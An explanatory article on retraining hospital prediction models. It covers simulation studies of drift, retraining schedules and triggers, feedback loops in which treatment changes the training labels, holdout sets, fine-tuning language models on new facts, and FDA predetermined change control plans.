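In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital near Perth, Australia, would admit. They then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

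| | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual risk | 4.7 points | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in beds needed per day | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Retraining nearly halved the error in the number of beds, but doing it twice as often brought no further gain. (The paper's abstract swaps the two bed errors for the retrained models.) Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the six years. One reason may be that each retraining used all the earlier records. By the end of 2022, the newest quarter made up less than 4% of the records, so a recent change in who came to the hospital had little influence on the model.

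A similar simulation, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, found an average calibration gap of 3.1 points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with none. In both studies, nobody acted on the predictions, so they didn't affect the records. The gains could be smaller for a model that changes how doctors treat patients.

### On a schedule or after a failed test?

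How often to retrain depends on what it costs and how fast the model declines. Suppose a model makes d more errors per month for each month since its last retraining, an error costs c and a retraining costs R. If the hospital retrains every T months, the average monthly cost is R/T + cdT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2R/(cd))

If d is 2, an error costs $5,000, and retraining and retesting cost $80,000, the best interval is four months. If the model's performance declines at a quarter of that rate, the best interval is eight months. The formula assumes that performance declines steadily and that retraining always restores it to its original level. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds that the decision depends on future performance, which nobody knows in advance.

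Retraining only after performance drops should avoid unnecessary updates. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this approach with a fixed schedule in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limit on the number of retrainings. One trigger retrained the model when its recent error rate passed a threshold, and another used a statistical test for a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy after a shift in artificial data, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

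| | Sudden shift | Gradual shift | Shift that keeps reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Statistical test | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrained | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The error threshold did badly because random variation triggered it, which used up about two-thirds or more of its retrainings before the real shift came. The statistical test was too conservative and often missed gradual change. The triggers did slightly better than the schedule when the shift kept reversing, but that difference could be due to chance.

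Delay also matters. When training and release took 520 time steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one was still in progress.

Dasari's preprint tested only a simple linear model that received each outcome immediately. Hospitals wait days or weeks for outcomes, which would probably make triggers less effective. But better triggers may outperform a schedule. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports a small artificial test in which retraining in response to errors made the model more accurate for the same number of retrainings. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) found that software that learned when to retrain did better than a schedule with the same number of updates, even when outcomes were delayed.

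A hospital could reasonably test its model on a schedule and retrain only when a test fails and someone has found the cause. This avoids retraining in response to random variation in one week's results, although a test with few true cases can still miss a slow decline in performance.

### Releasing a new version

Developers should hold out the most recent months of data and test the retrained model on them. A test on a random sample of all past patients would be easier to pass, because the model would have trained on other patients from the same weeks.

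The new version should then run on live data without showing its alarms. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 hospital models, whose AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past records. One likely cause was that some archived data weren't available when the models made their predictions.

A silent trial also lets the hospital compare the two versions on the same patients. Suppose both score 5,000 patients, and 90 get an alarm only from the old version while 110 get one only from the new version. Doctors need to read only those 200 charts to find out which version catches more cases. If 12 of the 90 and 25 of the 110 have sepsis, the new version catches 13 more cases and raises seven more false alarms. The doctors should judge each patient's condition at the time of the score, because staff saw and acted on only the old version's alarms.

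If the new version does better, the hospital can release it on one ward, check the results and then extend it to others. A fault would then affect fewer patients, although one ward may have too few patients to reveal a rare fault. The old version should keep running in the background so that staff can return to it the same day. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan, a record of who approved each update, and limits, set in advance, at which the hospital suspends the system.

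### When treatment changes the records

These checks can miss a fault that arises because the model's alarms lead to effective treatment. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 80 (40%) would deteriorate without early treatment. Treatment prevents 60 of these cases, so the hospital's records show that only 20 of the 200 patients (10%) deteriorated. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk for such patients at 10%. If the alarm threshold is 15%, the retrained model would not flag them, and 80 of the next 200 would deteriorate instead of 20.

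Testing the new version on recent records won't reveal the mistake, because 10% is the correct risk in those records for patients who got an alarm and treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment. Recalibration can cause the same harm. If the sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study appeared to overestimate risk partly because doctors were preventing sepsis, lowering its predictions to match the records would make it less useful.

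Older records slow the process. If the developers keep records of 200 patients from before launch and add records of 200 treated patients before each retraining, the estimated risk falls to 25%, then 20%, and drops below 15% only at the sixth retraining.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used intensive-care records to simulate retraining a model after doctors had acted on its predictions. They assumed that doctors prevented 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted, then retrained it and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one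 retraining.

The effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. To represent neglect, the simulation also relabeled as deaths 1% of the patients the model had correctly left unflagged. If about 10% of patients die, that adds roughly as many wrong-looking labels as the prevented deaths do. These extra deaths are among patients who look healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must raise many more false alarms.

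One model can also distort the training data of another. In the same study, doctors used a model to prevent acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. A new model that predicted death then had 8% to 15% lower specificity than it would have had without the kidney model.

### When predictions make themselves come true

Retraining can also distort predictions in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a certain group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so the hospital doesn't offer them the treatment, and they die. After retraining on these outcomes, the model gives the group a 0% chance.

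Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays. The model began with a false positive rate of 20%, and every false prediction of death became a recorded death. With full trust in the model, its false positive rate rose with each update. For one type of model, the AUROC stayed about the same, so a hospital that tracked only that metric would have missed the problem.

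Adam and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. About 10% of the patients died, so in the first round every 1,000 patients would include 100 real deaths and 180 false ones. The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement instead.

In the simulation without feedback, a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) updated every year did better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but adding feedback reversed this result. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the latest data, and slowest when each update also used the original records.

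This conflicts with one of Dasari's recommendations. In his simulations, a model that adjusted itself slightly after every case did so well that full retraining made no practical difference, and he advises companies to invest in such updates. But the outcomes in his simulations didn't depend on the model's predictions. Where they do, as in a hospital, constantly updating the model on the latest cases is probably the riskiest choice.

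There is less evidence from real hospitals than from simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of SPARRA, a score used in Scotland. Family doctors could see the previous version's scores and may have prevented some of the admissions it predicted, so the developers had to consider this when planning the replacement.

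### Measuring the risk without treatment

The most direct correction is to train the next version on a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors probably had a reason not to treat them.

Holdout patients lose the benefit of the alarms. If the hospital holds out 20 of the 200 patients in the example, about eight will deteriorate, and alarms would have prevented six of those cases. But if the retrained model stops flagging the whole group, 60 more patients will deteriorate in every later group of 200. Even a holdout of 20 patients is usually enough to distinguish a 40% risk from a 10% one.

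A larger holdout makes the model more accurate but denies more patients the model's benefit. Suppose each held-out patient loses a benefit b, and every other patient loses a/n because the model is inaccurate, where n is the size of the holdout. The total loss across N patients is smallest when n = √(aN/b). If a/b is 10, a hospital system with 100,000 patients should hold out 1,000 (1%), but a hospital with 1,000 patients should hold out 100 (10%). Small hospitals would therefore do better to share a holdout set.

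Where a holdout is unacceptable, developers can compare patients just above and just below the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 15%, a patient with a 15.1% risk is very similar to one with a 14.9% risk, but only the first gets an alarm. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change over time. The method fails if staff adjust a patient's readings to get an alarm. It works best for patients near a threshold, who may respond differently from those at very high risk.

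Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models address the problem directly, but ideally they would be trained on data from randomised trials. If they are trained on ordinary records, their estimate of a treatment's effect can include the effects of whatever led doctors to choose that treatment.

Easier corrections leave the affected patients out of the retraining data or mark them, with mixed results. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or adding an input that identified them, but neither restored specificity. Both methods require a record of who acted on which alarm. Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact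 of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems promptly start keeping such a record.

### Right before the update, wrong after it

A new version can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one got right. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied updates that added data available for only some patients, such as laboratory results. In one experiment, the hospital's alert list contained the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Compared with ordinary retraining, the update flagged more of the admitted patients who had laboratory results. Among admitted patients without them, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in all five racial groups. For those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, it fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

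A patient can lose her alert even if her own score doesn't change. If the list has 20 places and she ranks 18th, she drops off when laboratory results move five other patients above her. This is why keeping the old model and only adding a term for the laboratory results didn't solve the problem. Changing the alert list helped more than any change to the model. A hospital could, for example, reserve some places for patients without laboratory results.

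Developers can also train a new version to preserve what the old one got right. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes measuring this as the share of the old version's correctly ranked patient pairs that the new version also ranks correctly. Training for this measure reduced new mistakes in the 2026 experiments, but the resulting models also corrected fewer of the old ones.

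New mistakes are especially dangerous when users have learned where the old version was weak. Suppose a doctor uses a model on 900 adults and 100 children. She knows it often fails on children, so she checks its answers for them and corrects every mistake.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 adults | 9 | 18 |
| Errors on 100 children | 30 | 10 |
| Total errors | 39 | 28 |
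| Errors left if she checks only the children | 9 | 18 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but twice as many reach a patient. The hospital should tell users which kinds of case the model now handles less reliably, as well as how much it has improved on average. If the hospital updates the model every month, users may never learn when to trust it.

### Teaching a language model new facts

Developers can add facts to a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of examples whose answers were new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many of them it learned.

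One explanation is that such examples train the model to state things it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two other studies. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If so, developers could make "I don't know" the training answer to those questions. Sun and colleagues found that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the name of a new drug might therefore suggest it for the wrong disease.

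These experiments mostly tested answers from memory, so they are weak evidence about a model that can look things up. They also don't show that all fine-tuning is harmful. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models learn most of their facts during initial training, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many facts and skills, so changing them to fit new cardiology guidelines could damage the model's answers about children's doses. Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones or penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They also need to retest every task the hospital relies on, including those the update wasn't meant to affect.

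Training on text that a model wrote can also make a system less reliable. I.M. Matters reports an editorial's warning that language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. Rare facts are likely to disappear first. Suppose one medical note in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model mentions it at exactly the same rate. If the model writes 1,000 notes, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A model trained only on those notes would never see the disease, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. After five such rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73%. Keeping the original human notes in the training data prevents this, so a hospital that uses AI to draft notes should label the AI-drafted ones.

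For facts that change, updating the documents the model searches is usually better than fine-tuning. A pharmacist can correct a dose in the document store in a minute, see which version the model used and undo the change if it was wrong. The correction doesn't alter any weights, so it can't cause forgetting. The model can still retrieve an outdated copy or misreport the right one, so staff need to delete old versions and test the answers. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching behaviour, such as the format of a discharge summary or when to ask for a missing test result.

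### Errors that retraining can't remove

Some errors remain however often developers retrain.

- **Facts with no pattern.** If nobody has written down a patient's allergy, more training on other patients' records won't reveal it. The singleton-rate theorem applies to facts like this. Retraining can add a fact once it appears in the data, but not the ones that are still missing.
- **Outcomes that the inputs don't determine.** Retraining can't separate patients with identical readings, only some of whom will develop sepsis. That takes a new measurement.
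- **Events after the data end.** A model trained on records up to June can't know that a regulator withdrew a drug in July.

The last kind is a particular problem after a sudden change in medical practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a drug safety alert. Someone can edit a rule-based system the same day, but no one can retrain a predictive model until there are enough cases of the new practice. In the meantime, the hospital has to block the affected recommendations with a rule or switch the model off.

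### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices seek approval for future updates in advance. A manufacturer does this by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to market the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024).

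A predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every six months with the same inputs. It might also require the manufacturer to keep the old version if the retrained model's sensitivity is below 88%, or falls by more than three percentage points in any patient group. A change outside the plan, such as using the model on children for the first time, could require a new application.

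The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, after an earlier final version in December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three main routes to market, as well as labelling and quality control. Plans are optional, so a hospital has to ask whether a product has one and which changes it allows.

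Advance approval encourages manufacturers to fix known faults quickly and to choose their tests before they see the results. Its main weakness is that it depends on the quality of those tests. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) called an earlier FDA proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because it allowed updates without accounting for how treatment affects the records. The criticism predates the current guidance, but it still applies to any plan that tests new versions only on ordinary hospital records. In the example of the 200 patients, a model that gave them a 10% risk would pass such a test. A plan could prevent this by requiring a holdout set.

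Balcarcel and colleagues argue that models that change need frequent checks after approval, as well as approval before use. A plan could also require these checks, but the manufacturer would need outcome data from the hospitals that use its device.
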